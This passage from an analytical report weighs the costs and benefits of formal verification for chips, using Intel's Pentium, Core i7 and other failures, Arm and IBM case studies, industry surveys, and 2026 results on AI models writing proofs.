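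The charge also depended on decisions that Intel made after the flawed chips had shipped. If Intel had offered everyone a replacement in November, fewer people might have heard of the problem and asked for one. Pentium engineer Ken Shoemaker suggested that the outcry was also due to the error being easy to reproduce. Anyone could type in a division known to fail and see the wrong answer, even though they were unlikely to encounter one by chance. Intel may have recovered some of the loss. Colwell thought the affair might have benefited the company overall, because it made the Pentium famous and showed that Intel would stand behind its products.

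### The 2011 chipset fault

A faulty chip in 2011 cost Intel more, and no logic proof would have prevented the fault. Intel announced it on 31 January 2011, in a support chip code-named Cougar Point that connects a processor to disk drives and other devices. The company expected to spend $700m on repairs and replacements and to lose about $300m of revenue that quarter while it switched production to a corrected version. In its annual report, Intel (2012) put the final cost of repair and replacement at $733m.

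*The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011) reports Intel vice-president Steve Smith's explanation that the cause was a single transistor in the clock circuit for four of the chip's six disk connections. The transistor had a very thin insulating layer and needed only a low voltage, but Intel's design supplied too much. Current leaked through the transistor, and the leakage could grow until the connections failed. Shimpi gives at least a 5% chance that some of them would fail within three years of normal use.

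The transistor was left over from an earlier design and did nothing useful. Intel fixed the fault by cutting off the transistor's power, which did not change the chip's function. A model of the chip's logic would have been the same with or without the excess voltage, so the scope share s of a logic proof is zero for this class of error. An industry blog on Design & Reuse describes the mistake as connecting a low-voltage device to a higher-voltage supply. A different kind of check, one that compares each transistor's rating with its supply, might have found it.

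Ordinary simulation would have missed the fault for the same reason. Intel found it by running chips at raised temperature and voltage, which imitates years of wear. By then, computers containing the chip had been on sale for only about three weeks, and Intel had shipped around 8 million chips. The final bill comes to about $92 per chip. If Intel had needed another year to find the fault, it would have had to replace several times as many chips.

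### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that let one program steal another's data. Both exploit the way fast processors work ahead. A processor may fetch data and start calculating with it before it finishes checking whether the program is allowed to read it. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the abandoned work still affects how long later operations take. An attacker can measure those times and deduce the data.

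Chips vulnerable to Meltdown still gave the right final answer for every instruction. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, explain that the flaw was not a functional correctness problem in the classic sense. They describe a likely specification in which an instruction that reads memory must return the stored value if the read is permitted, and may return anything otherwise. Engineers leave such gaps on purpose, because a circuit that can return anything in rare cases is easier to make fast or efficient. The specification therefore allowed the instruction to return a secret value, and a proof against it would have succeeded on a vulnerable chip. Tests would have passed too, since they compare results with the same expectations.

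The cost of these flaws is harder to estimate than for the Pentium, because it was spread across many organisations and no single company's accounts contain the total. Intel did not recall the affected processors. Software companies wrote patches, and computer owners installed them and accepted that some programs ran more slowly.

The two Intel engineers later showed that formal tools can find related leaks once somebody states what to look for. They studied the part of an Intel Core processor that does calculations, where the company already used symbolic simulation to prove that results were correct. They added a second requirement that an operation's result may depend only on the data the operation is supposed to read.

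Symbolic simulation suits this requirement because it gives every unknown value a name. An ordinary simulator shows a 1 on the output but not where it came from. With symbolic simulation, any name in the output that does not belong to the operation's inputs is suspicious, so the engineers did not have to decide what the result should be in cases the specification left open.

In one example, a circuit handles both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and saves power by switching off the clock for its upper half during 8-bit operations, so the upper half of an earlier 16-bit number stays in the circuit. If the specification doesn't define the upper half of an 8-bit operation's output, the circuit can output this leftover data, which may be secret.

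The engineers examined about 2,000 operations and found that the specification left the results of 10.6% at least partly open. The check cleared most of these, leaving 2.2% of all the operations for closer study. The engineers found the first real leak in less than a month, and within about two months they had found several previously unknown ways for data to leak inside this part of the chip. Intel dealt with them during design, so none became a security hole in the final product.

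Two months is little extra time, but the work relied on specifications and tools that Intel had built up over some twenty years. The study is also limited as evidence about Spectre and Meltdown. The engineers did not examine the circuits mainly responsible for Meltdown, and their requirement covers the values that operations return, not the timing from which the attacks read secrets.

### The 2024 instability

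In 2024, owners of Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors reported frequent crashes. Intel said in July that microcode, the low-level program inside the processor, was requesting too much voltage. In September, Intel added that high voltage and heat were ageing a clock circuit in the processor's cores. New microcode corrected the voltage requests but could not restore chips that had already deteriorated. Intel extended the warranty on affected processors by two years, so it pays part of the cost through individual claims over a long period.

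A logic proof might have prevented part of this failure. Engineers can specify a maximum voltage and try to prove that the microcode never requests more. But they first need physical tests of how transistors age to determine what maximum is safe. If they had set the limit too high, the proof would have succeeded and the chips would still have worn out.

### What can famous failures show?

These four cases are a poor basis for estimating s, because people remember them for their cost and publicity, and errors that reach the news may differ from errors in general. A logic proof could clearly have covered the Pentium error, might have covered part of the 2024 instability, and would have missed the other two unless someone had thought of a new requirement. An estimate from these cases alone would put s between a quarter and a half.

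The Pentium shows how strong this selection is. Intel's 1995 list of known errors in the chip had 21 entries, but few people remember any except the division error. Another Pentium error, which came to light in 1997, let a short sequence of instructions freeze the whole computer. It seems more serious than a slightly wrong quotient, but an operating system update solved it. A company that used $475m as the typical loss from a logic error that reaches customers would greatly overestimate the benefit of a proof.

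Famous cases also provide no estimate of p. To estimate how often designs suffer an expensive escape, a company would also need to count the designs that did not, and articles rarely cover those. It would also need to know how many errors testing and proof had already removed. The cases do show that certain kinds of failure happen and that a single one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

These past costs are a poor guide to the largest possible loss, because sales volumes and remedies change. O'Leary cites a 2003 estimate of $12bn, about 25 times the Pentium charge, but his slide does not show how it was calculated. At the 2011 cost of about $92 a chip, $12bn would replace about 130 million chips, so the estimate makes sense only if an error stays hidden through a very large production run and most owners get a replacement.

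Intel has also become better at avoiding chip replacements. The Pentium's microcode could not be changed after manufacture, but from the Pentium Pro in 1995 onwards, Intel could load small corrections when a computer started. Intel added this feature for its own testing and, as Shirriff notes, came to value it for repairs after the division error. A patch can make a recall unnecessary, but it may slow the processor down and cannot fix a physical fault like the one in 2011.

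Whether a proof is worth its price can depend on which loss figure is used. Suppose recalls are the only concern. If a recall costs $475m, the hypothetical $6m proof from the worked example pays for itself by cutting the chance of a recall by about 1.3 percentage points. If a recall costs $12bn, a cut of 0.05 percentage points is enough.

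## What has formal verification cost and found on real chips?

A $6m proof can pay for itself by cutting the chance of an expensive recall by about a percentage point, but a company needs evidence that proofs reduce the risk that much. Intel has published unusually detailed records of two projects. Its engineers added proofs to a full testing programme on the Pentium 4, and later replaced most of the testing for one large part of the Core i7 with proofs.

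### The Pentium 4: proof on top of testing

In December 1999, Intel sent the Pentium 4 design to be manufactured, after the company's first large-scale use of formal verification. *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) reports how engineers found the 7,855 logic bugs they recorded before then.

| Method | Bugs found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating one section of the chip | 3,411 | 43% |
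| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| Reading the code | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal verification, equivalence checking and minor categories | 492 | 6% |

Simulation found 5,809 of these bugs, and formal verification of the RTL found just over 100, or about 1.3%. But Bentley believes that without formal verification, Intel would have missed about 20 of those 100 before tape-out. Intel had aimed many of its proofs at the floating-point circuits and the instruction decoder because earlier finished chips had contained bugs in those areas.

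One of the 20 was in multiplication. The exact product of two long numbers has too many digits to store, so the circuit drops the lowest ones and rounds the rest. If a program has asked for rounding up, the circuit needs to know whether any of the dropped digits was a 1, and it records this in a "sticky" bit. For some operands the sticky bit was wrong. They had this form:

a = X × 2^(i+15) + 2^i

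b = Y × 2^(j+15) + 2^j, where i + j = 54

X and Y can be any whole numbers that fit. Multiplying out gives:

a × b = XY × 2^84 + (X + Y) × 2^69 + 2^54

The last term is a 1 at position 54, with only zeros below it and in the 14 positions above it. The sticky bit should have recorded that 1.

Bentley puts the chance that random operands trigger the error at about 1 in 5 × 10^20. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 1.5 × 10^21 random multiplications for a 95% chance of triggering the error. A finished Pentium 4 running at 1.5 GHz would take about 32,000 years to run them, even if it could test one pair of numbers every cycle.

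Random testing could never have found this error, but customers might never have met it either. Bentley writes that letting it reach customers could have led to a recall like the one for the Pentium division error. But with random operands, the multiplication error is more than 50 billion times rarer than the division error. If 100 million users each did 4.2 million multiplications a day, the number IBM had assumed for divisions, the error would occur about once every 3,000 years among all of them. The true rate could be much higher, because real operands are not random and round numbers contain many zeros. Still, an error that is hard to find by testing may have a very low p in the decision rule, because customers are also unlikely to meet it.

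### Why a count of bugs misleads

Formal verification found 1.3% of the Pentium 4's bugs, but this figure understates its value in some ways because tests had the first chance to find bugs, as Intel intended. Schubert (2003), in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors*, explains that the proofs were mainly meant to establish that critical functions were correct, and that tests remained a more efficient way to find obvious bugs.

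The count also gives every bug the same weight. Bentley cites a study in which 12.7% of the Pentium 4 bugs examined came from slips such as typing errors, and 8% from rare cases that a designer had handled wrongly. Almost any test would expose some of the slips, yet each counts as much as the multiplication error. A finished proof that finds no bugs adds nothing to the count, although it rules out a whole class of errors. According to Schubert, by 2003 nobody had found a design error in any area of the Pentium 4 that Intel had formally verified.

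In other ways the count overstates the value of proof. If Bentley is right about the 20 bugs, Intel's other checks would have caught the remaining 80 or so anyway, so these do not count towards p. The figure of 20 is a judgement by Intel's own engineers. Schubert reports a similar number, 18 critical bugs, and says experts on the project considered some of the errors found by proof to be probable escapes. Nobody could check such judgements by repeating a project without the proofs. Tests on the first manufactured chips might also have caught some of the 20, which would have meant a respin instead of a recall.

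The effort that went into the Pentium 4 proofs is harder to establish than their results. Bentley says that the whole validation team grew from 10 people to about 70, but not how many of them worked on proofs. By tape-out, the team had more than 10,000 proofs to maintain and rerun as the design changed. Schubert reports how long it took to prove one difficult property, that the memory unit clears certain registers when it has to abandon an instruction. The first proof took 12 person-quarters, or three years of one engineer's time. Adapting it to the next version of the chip took 5 person-quarters, and the version after that took 1.5. The time fell partly because engineers reused the earlier proof and partly because Intel had switched to a more powerful tool.

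### The Core i7: proof instead of testing

Intel used formal proof as the main check on the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of the chip that does calculations. The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the simple steps that a processor breaks a program's instructions into.

Intel normally tests a cluster in three stages, according to Kaivola and colleagues. Engineers begin with easy inputs to see whether the design basically works, go on to hard inputs that stress rare cases, and then run random tests until they reach their coverage goals. For the execution cluster, they made full use of the easy inputs, ran a moderate number of the hard ones and dropped the random tests. Intel still simulated the whole chip.

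The proofs took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working on them at any time. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the work cost $6m, the same as the invented proof in the worked example. But the team was about the size of a normal testing team for a cluster, or perhaps slightly larger, and it did most of that team's job, so ΔC was close to zero. Rerunning the proofs also took a fraction of the computing that simulation would have needed. With ΔC that low, the decision depends mainly on whether dropping the tests lets more errors through.

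Much of the labour went into specifications. For every microinstruction, and every entry point through which it could reach the cluster, the engineers proved a statement of this form:

if the assumptions hold, then result = spec(microinstruction, input data)

Intel's manuals describe the instructions that programmers use, but many of the internal microinstructions had no precise documentation, and these took the most work to specify. The engineers also had to decide which results could be left unspecified. Even when the manual listed a result as undefined, the chip might have to match earlier processors so that old programs would still run.

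The engineers also had to prove their assumptions. To save power, the Core i7 switches off the clock in idle parts of the circuit, so they could not take for granted that a value moves to the next stage in each cycle. They had to establish an invariant, a description of the circuit's internal state that is true at the start and stays true after every step. It had about 800 parts. Kaivola and colleagues call finding such invariants "something of a black art".

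### What the Core i7 proofs missed

Three errors in the execution cluster, the fewest of any cluster, reached the first manufactured chips, and Intel fixed them before the processor went on sale. The proofs also missed two errors that full-chip simulation caught before tape-out.

| Error | Where it came to light | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when storing negative infinity in one situation | Manufactured chip | The specification left the case open |
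| Two threads set a mode at the same moment and one setting was lost | Manufactured chip | Engineers had not yet done the proof |
| Wrong type of fault reported for some memory accesses | Manufactured chip | The specified protocol between two clusters was itself wrong |
| A floating-point flag raised when it should not have been | Full-chip simulation | The specification lacked an intended change |
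| Reading a stored constant corrupted the flags of the next comparison | Full-chip simulation | Engineers had not yet done the proof |

In the decision rule, the three wrong specifications reduced the scope share s, and the two unfinished proofs reduced the detection probability d. None of the five errors got past a finished proof against a correct specification.

The proof missed the wrongly raised flag because the specification and the RTL contained the same mistake. Engineers had carried both over from an earlier project, and neither included a change that the new chip was supposed to have. Full-chip simulation exposed the error. Kaivola and colleagues think that automatically comparing their specifications with the simulation model would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors.

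The low number of escapes is weaker evidence for proof than it looks, because the clusters differ. Bentley reports that the memory cluster was the largest source of hardware bugs on both the Pentium 4 and the Pentium Pro, at around 25%. *Arm Cortex-A processor team focuses on formal* (Edwards, 2018) reports that memory systems accounted for close to two-thirds of the bugs that one team at the chip designer Arm tracked. The correct behavior of an execution cluster is unusually clear, since arithmetic has right answers, so it might have had few escapes with ordinary testing too. Intel had also been formally verifying parts of it for years. The engineers who did the proofs claim only that the quality was at least comparable to what testing achieves.

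### Four ways to use proof

Kaivola and colleagues distinguish four uses of formal verification. Engineers can check the underlying algorithms, add proofs to a full testing programme, split the verification of a component between proof and testing, or make proof the main method.

Formal verification overlaps least with testing when it is used to check algorithms. Simulation usually can't start until the RTL is written, so before then the only alternative is for people to read and discuss the design. Intel found its early attempts at formally verifying algorithms very encouraging.

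Adding proofs to full testing tends to look like a poor investment when managers compare the number of bugs found with the cost. Suppose a component has 200 bugs and the tests find 196 of them. The last four are probably in obscure parts of the design. A small proof effort that covers the main functions will find nothing new, while a thorough one will cost a lot and find four bugs. The decision rule can still favor the thorough effort, because one of the four might have forced a recall. Intel therefore usually limited proofs on top of full testing to places where an error would be very visible and expensive. Kaivola and colleagues make an exception for bounded model checking, which has worked well for hunting bugs in selected areas.

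Splitting a component between formal verification and simulation saves little testing. Engineers rely on coverage-driven tests to reach both listed and unlisted situations. If they prove some of the listed behaviour correct and stop testing it, they also lose the tests that happened to exercise nearby behaviour. They then need almost as many tests as before to have the same confidence in the rest.

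Edwards reports a related disappointment at Arm, where engineers expected formal verification and simulation to help each other but found that few of the properties they wrote were very useful for both. IBM combined the two more successfully. Paruthi, in *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification*, describes how engineers on its POWER7 processor wrote checks that worked in both simulators and formal tools. They found hundreds of bugs with formal methods, and IBM then planned to verify more pieces of logic by proof alone and drop them from the simulation plan. This avoids the problem of the shared component, because engineers stop simulating the whole piece rather than only some of its behaviour.

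For proof to be the main method, the proofs must cover pieces as large as the ones testers work on, and everything the tests would have checked. They must also connect with the simulation of the rest of the chip, which Intel achieved by turning its assumptions into automatic checks. Finally, they must keep pace with a design that changes every day, so Intel reran some of its proofs each night and all of them each week.

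Speed is the hardest of these to achieve without experience. Kaivola and colleagues say that a team needs "recipes", or methods that have worked on similar circuits. Without them, engineers may have to solve a research problem before they can verify anything, and they cannot predict how long that will take. Baumgartner's *Integrating FV Into Main-Stream Verification* (2006) describes the worst outcome from IBM's point of view, in which engineers spend months writing a formal specification that the tool cannot handle, and the company pays all of ΔC for almost no benefit.

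Arm reduced the work of writing specifications. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes software that translates Arm's manual for one family of processors into a specification for a model checker. The manual runs to more than 2,500 pages and covers 1,280 instruction encodings. Arm first tested the specification on billions of instructions, using tests it normally runs on processors. For each new processor, engineers only had to write the part that reads the programmer-visible state out of the circuit. Reid and colleagues preferred this automated approach to theorem proving because it is hard to hire enough experts.

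The tool found bugs on all eight processors to which Arm applied it, including some that would have been hard to find by simulation. One appeared only after a particular sequence of at least five instructions. Another caused a processor to merge two neighbouring instructions when it should have kept them separate. Arm had tests to check that merging happened when it should, but testing that it never happens at any other time is much harder. These results come from bounded model checking, so they do not rule out errors that appear only after a longer sequence than the tool checked.

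### Figures from smaller studies

In his 2013 talk *How Formal Verification Can Please Your Project Manager (too)*, Arm engineer Laurent Arditi estimated that formal verification found 25% of the bugs for 10% of the verification cost. Two accounts of the talk differ on the share of bugs it found in the Cortex-A12 processor. *Mark Wallace of Cavium's Jasper User Group (JUG'13) Trip Report* (Wallace, 2014) gives 25% of 963 real bugs, or about 240. *Using Formal to Find Bugs in ARM Microprocessors* (McLellan, 2013) gives 18%, or about 173, but adds that the share might be as high as 25%. On another processor that Arm was still developing, the share was 36%.

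McLellan describes the return on formal verification as 2.5 times that of simulation, which seems to be 25% divided by 10%. A direct comparison gives a slightly different answer. If formal verification found 25% of the bugs for 10% of the cost, everything else found 75% for 90%. Formal verification then found three times as many bugs per dollar:

(25 / 10) / (75 / 90) = 3

With 18% of the bugs, the ratio is about 2. Neither ratio measures how many of the bugs would otherwise have escaped. Wallace reports that simulation would never have found some of them, while McLellan notes that enough simulation finds most bugs but formal verification finds them much earlier. Finding bugs earlier also spares engineers from changing the design late in the project, when changes are hardest to handle.

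One reason for caution is that Arditi spoke at a meeting for users of Jasper's formal verification software and wanted to show managers that the investment pays. Engineers whose projects failed are also less likely to give talks at a supplier's event. Other speakers at the meeting also reported successes. Nvidia engineers had found 41 bugs in circuits that switch off clocks, half of them after simulation had supposedly reached high coverage. Sony reported full coverage of a timing circuit with 25% less human effort than simulation, which never reached the required level.

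Experience within Arm also varied more than the 25% figure suggests. On the *FMCAD 2009 Panel*, Hunter's list of Arm's failures included using formal verification to prove the small checks that designers put in their code. This seemed to be of low value, although it had recently exposed one problem. By 2013 Arditi was recommending the same checks as an easy place to start, because designers had already written them for simulation.

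One programme applied formal verification to about 40 processor components and found more than 200 design flaws, with at least one in almost every component. Its engineers estimated that 15% of the flaws, or about 30, would have evaded simulation, and some had already survived one to two years of it. The programme was probably IBM's, because its engineers called their method "functional formal verification", the term Paruthi uses for IBM's work, and Paruthi describes a sizeable effort of this kind on the POWER4 processor. If so, the people who made the estimate were assessing their own method. The same is true of Baumgartner's report that many IBM projects believed formal verification had saved them at least one round of chip manufacturing.

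The 15% is close to Intel's figure for the Pentium 4, where other methods seemed unable to find about 20 of just over 100 bugs. A company that knows only how many bugs its proofs have found could start by assuming that testing would have missed about 15–20% of them. The actual share depends on how much the company has already tested the design. Nvidia's was about half because its engineers had already simulated part of the design thoroughly.

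Direct comparisons of working time are rare. In eeNews Europe's *A low risk high reward approach to adopting formal methods*, a team that designs processor subsystems reports that it formally verified in four engineer-weeks what had taken six weeks of work with random tests. On the Core i7, however, Intel needed about as many people for proof as for testing.

### The case for simulation

Foretellix argues that simulation finds many more hardware bugs than formal verification does, and usually far more important bugs per hour of work, especially in large and loosely defined parts of a design. The author has spent his career on simulation and says he is not an expert on formal verification. He accepts that engineers verify some components, such as floating-point units, almost entirely by proof. He gives no figures, but Bentley's support his claim about the number of bugs, since simulation found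 5,809 and proof found just over 100.

Arm's figures on bugs per dollar suggest the opposite. Both claims can be true, because the cost of finding a bug depends on when you look for it. Early tests on a new design find bugs almost every time they run, while later tests mostly repeat earlier checks. By the time the Pentium 4 was ready for manufacture, Intel was simulating 5 to 6 billion cycles a week on several thousand computers. Its tests had reached almost 90% of 2.5 million listed conditions within units of the chip and 75% of 250,000 conditions involving several units. A company deciding whether to add a proof should compare it with the next few months of testing, not with the average cost of all the bugs that testing has already found.

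Improving the tests is sometimes cheaper than writing a proof. Intel's engineers wrote more than 12,000 tests to explore the Pentium 4's instruction set, and were surprised to find that the tests exercised less than 10% of the possible paths through its microcode. The test writers had avoided slow operations such as page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not in memory, because full-chip simulation was already so slow. When the engineers added these operations, they found several more bugs. A proof might have found the same bugs, but it would have been worth choosing only if it cost less than rewriting some tests.

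Simulation also has practical advantages that bug counts don't measure. Baumgartner explains that it remained IBM's main method partly because engineers already had the tools, skills and test programs for it, and because it could handle a whole processor. One floating-point unit had 15,000 lines of design code, while a reference model of the same arithmetic needed only 500. Much of the extra code made the circuit fast, economical and easy to manufacture, and a formal tool had to handle all of it. IBM's formal team was much smaller than its simulation team, so the engineers reserved proof for the most complex logic and for emergencies late in a project.

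### What an industry survey can and cannot show

Case studies from Intel, Arm and IBM describe large companies with experts in formal verification. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers a broader group of 604 people, 320 of whom worked on projects to manufacture chips and 284 on projects with FPGAs, chips whose wiring engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verification took about half of the time on their projects, and most of the projects were behind schedule.

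First-silicon success is the share of chip projects whose first manufactured version is good enough for production. Its fall from 14.4% to 5% since 2024 has attracted more attention than any other result. If all 320 people answered the question, 5% is 16 of them. The usual margin of error for a random sample of that size is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

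A change in who answered could explain part of it. The 2026 survey had especially many participants who worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design. Comparisons with earlier years are even more doubtful, because Siemens changed how it found participants between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports a success rate of 24% in the 2022 survey, and Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) called the next result, 14%, the lowest in two decades. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the company recruited from industry lists, including members of its own training site, until 2022 and used an outside supplier of survey participants from 2024. The company now advises against treating results from before and after the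 change as equivalent.

The survey cannot show why chips fail. First-silicon success fell while use of formal verification grew, but teams with the most difficult designs may be the most likely to use proofs. The decline therefore does not establish that proofs are useless, or that companies need more verification tools. Designs now also contain more processors and software, and 82.8% of participants in Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) use AI for verification beyond trial projects. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without proofs and record which errors escaped from each.

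Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in the answer. Foster, its chief verification scientist, has cited low first-silicon success as a reason the company is investing in one of its products. But he writes that the study's 2026 results do not establish that any single factor caused the decline.

SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* estimates, based on the Siemens survey, that around 30–35% of designs use formal verification. About half of that use consists of ready-made applications that run a fixed set of checks, such as whether wires connect the right points. The other half requires engineers to write their own properties, as they did at Intel. Among FPGA projects, almost 25% use engineers' own properties and more than 15% use automatic tools, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* Sigasi, a company that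 sells software to chip designers, reports that use of property checking on manufactured chips has been growing by about 5.8% a year. At that rate, it would take about 12 years to double.

### What a respin is worth avoiding

To estimate the monetary value of first-silicon success, a company needs to know what a respin costs. Its own manufacturing quotes and sales forecasts are a better basis than popular figures for the cost of a bug, which often have little evidence behind them. Albin (2016), in *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, tried to trace some of these figures to their origins. The copies he could obtain of one article contained no charts or numbers.

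Time is often a large part of the cost. Kaivola and colleagues say that an Intel processor usually needs 9 to 12 months of work after tape-out before it is ready for production. The Pentium 4 took 10 months, a record for a new Intel design of its type. Engineers can correct several errors in each new version during that period, so the cost of one error depends on whether it forces the company to make an extra version.

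Low first-silicon success makes this point important. In the worked example, the component had a 30% chance of causing a $10m respin, and the proof halved that chance, for a benefit of $1.5m. Now suppose that problems elsewhere give the chip a 93% chance of needing a respin anyway, independently of this component. Without the proof, the first version succeeds with this probability:

7% × 70% = 4.9%

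This is close to the industry figure for 2026. With the proof, the probability rises to 7% × 85%, or about 6%. The proof avoids a first respin in only about one project in a hundred, so the benefit falls from $1.5m to about $105,000. The $6m proof would still be worthwhile in that example, but only because it also prevents $7m of expected losses from recalls.

The calculation leaves out second and third respins, which most projects in the 2026 survey seem to need. Engineers can often fix an error they find in the first chips in a version they were going to make anyway, but if they find it only after that version comes back from the factory, the company has to pay for another one. A proof therefore saves the most money on respins when it exposes errors that tests on the first chips would also have missed.

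## Is AI making formal verification cheaper?

Most of ΔC, the extra cost of formal verification, is skilled labour. Intel spent about 20 person-years on proofs for one part of the Core i7, and few engineers can do this work. AI models can now write many proofs themselves, and results from 2026 show that this has made proofs much cheaper to write. But people still have to decide what to prove, and AI has made testing cheaper too.

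### What a proof cost before AI

The usual baseline is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access). In 2009 its developers finished proving that its C code meets its specification. Kleppmann gives the best-known figures: 8,700 lines of C, 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of work for each line of code.

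Klein et al. (2014) report that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and verifying it took 20.5. Nine of the verification person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The formal specifications took only seven person-months, while the proof took 11 person-years. More than half of the proof time went into establishing invariants, which Intel's engineers also found difficult on the Core i7.

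The whole seL4 project cost $362 per line of code, or about $3.1m. Klein et al. compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. By that rule seL4 would have cost $8.7m, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, and the result would have given less assurance than the proof. But $362 per line implies that a person-year costs only about $139,000. At the $300,000 assumed earlier for Intel's engineers, seL4 would cost about $780 per line, making its cost advantage much smaller.

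Proof looks more expensive when compared with ordinary engineering. Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering for embedded systems. A 2016 blog post from the team, microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, leaves out the reusable tools and finds that seL4 cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, a similar kernel without proofs. Klein et al. expected the gap to narrow with practice, and estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would take eight person-years, including the code. That is twice what a standard estimating tool gives for a kernel with no proof.

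Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but these could often crash the kernel or open a security hole. The 144 defects are a poor guide to the residual probability p, because student projects test code less thoroughly than a full test programme.

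### How a model writes a proof

In theorem proving, a person used to supply most of the steps, and a proof assistant program such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq checked them. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model supplies the steps. The model reads the current state of the proof, which lists the available facts and the remaining goal, and suggests 128 possible next steps. Isabelle tries each one and either reports an error or returns a new state. Other tools discard any state that has a counterexample, and the search continues from the most promising state left. If the search runs out of attempts, an older automatic prover tries to complete the proof.

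Many of the suggestions are wrong. The team logged 7.8 million attempts on 241 theorems that the system failed to prove, and about 70% of the attempts produced an error, usually because the model had cited a fact that did not exist. These errors waste computing time but cannot enter a finished proof, because the checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann adds that the checker is a small program that has itself been verified. Teams still have to close a few loopholes, since Lean lets an author mark a gap with the word "sorry" or assume a new axiom. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a circuit as proved only if the file does neither.

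The checker cannot catch a wrong specification, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. *Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple counter whose count stays the same if neither the reset signal nor the enable signal is on. A broken counter that never counts also has this property. A model could prove the property for the broken circuit, and the checker would be right to accept the proof because the theorem is true.

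### Kleppmann's forecast and the results of 2026

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. He expected proofs to become vastly cheaper, and thought AI-written code would increase demand for them because he would rather have a proof than human review. The process still needed an expert's guidance, but he thought it could become fully automatic within a few years. The hard part would then be writing the specification, which he considered far quicker than writing a proof. The seL4 project supports him on that point, since its specifications took seven person-months and its proof took 11 person-years.

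He and colleagues tested their system on theorems from seL4. The best version proved 2,167 of them, or 77.6%, compared with 40.3% for Isabelle's existing automatic prover and 7.8% for the best earlier AI system. Most of the theorems it proved were easy. Their human proofs make up only 36.2% of the proof lines in the test, and the success rate fell to about 20% for theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

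The team also reports that the system saves 79.8% of experts' proof-writing effort. This figure comes from a simulation in which the system received the first part of an existing human proof and tried to complete it. Nearly all the saving comes from theorems that the system could prove alone. When it received the first half of every proof, its success rate rose only from 77.6% to 79.2%. The calculation gives a two-line proof the same weight as a hundred-line one, so 36.2% is probably a better estimate of the labour saved.

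Computing was cheap by comparison. A proof took 139 minutes on average, though more than half took under ten. A version that used commercial models cost about $4.10 per theorem, so attempting all 29,125 theorems in the team's seL4 collection would cost about $120,000. But people had already written every theorem, including the intermediate ones, so they had already broken a large argument into manageable pieces.

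That system used small models, with at most seven billion parameters. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) gave a much larger job to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents wrote proofs about xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. One result is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The proof covers the compiled program running on several processor cores at once, and also accounts for power cuts. It has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of code, which is ten times the ratio for seL4. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

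The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework. That is about 0.6 person-years if both authors worked full time, compared with 20.5 for seL4. The comparison is rough because the xv6 team could build on methods that did not exist when the seL4 project began, and the xv6 theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever respond or that one program cannot read another's data. But xv6 has far more concurrency, which makes proofs harder. The ratio is more than 30 to 1, so the reduction in effort would still be large if these differences explained most of the gap.

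People still did demanding work on xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, but they did not have to read the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a project by one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions. In five weeks, AI agents produced everything from application code and a verified compiler to a processor design. The design was sent to a factory, which does not yet show that the chip works. No person reviewed the proofs, and no incorrect proof entered the project's record.

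Less expert users can benefit too. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) says he largely gave up formal verification for random testing about a decade ago because proofs did not scale. He considers the AI models of late 2025 a step change, and with their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. He is a computer scientist with years of experience in related methods, so an ordinary programmer might find such a proof harder.

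Prices are also falling. Mistral AI's *Leanstral*, announced in March 2026, is a free model for writing Lean proofs. The company tested it on tasks from a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. One run of the whole test cost $18 and scored 21.9, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 for $1,650. Less than four months later, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) scored 43.2 with eight attempts at each task, at a seventh of Opus's cost. These were mathematical tasks, and people had already decided what to prove.

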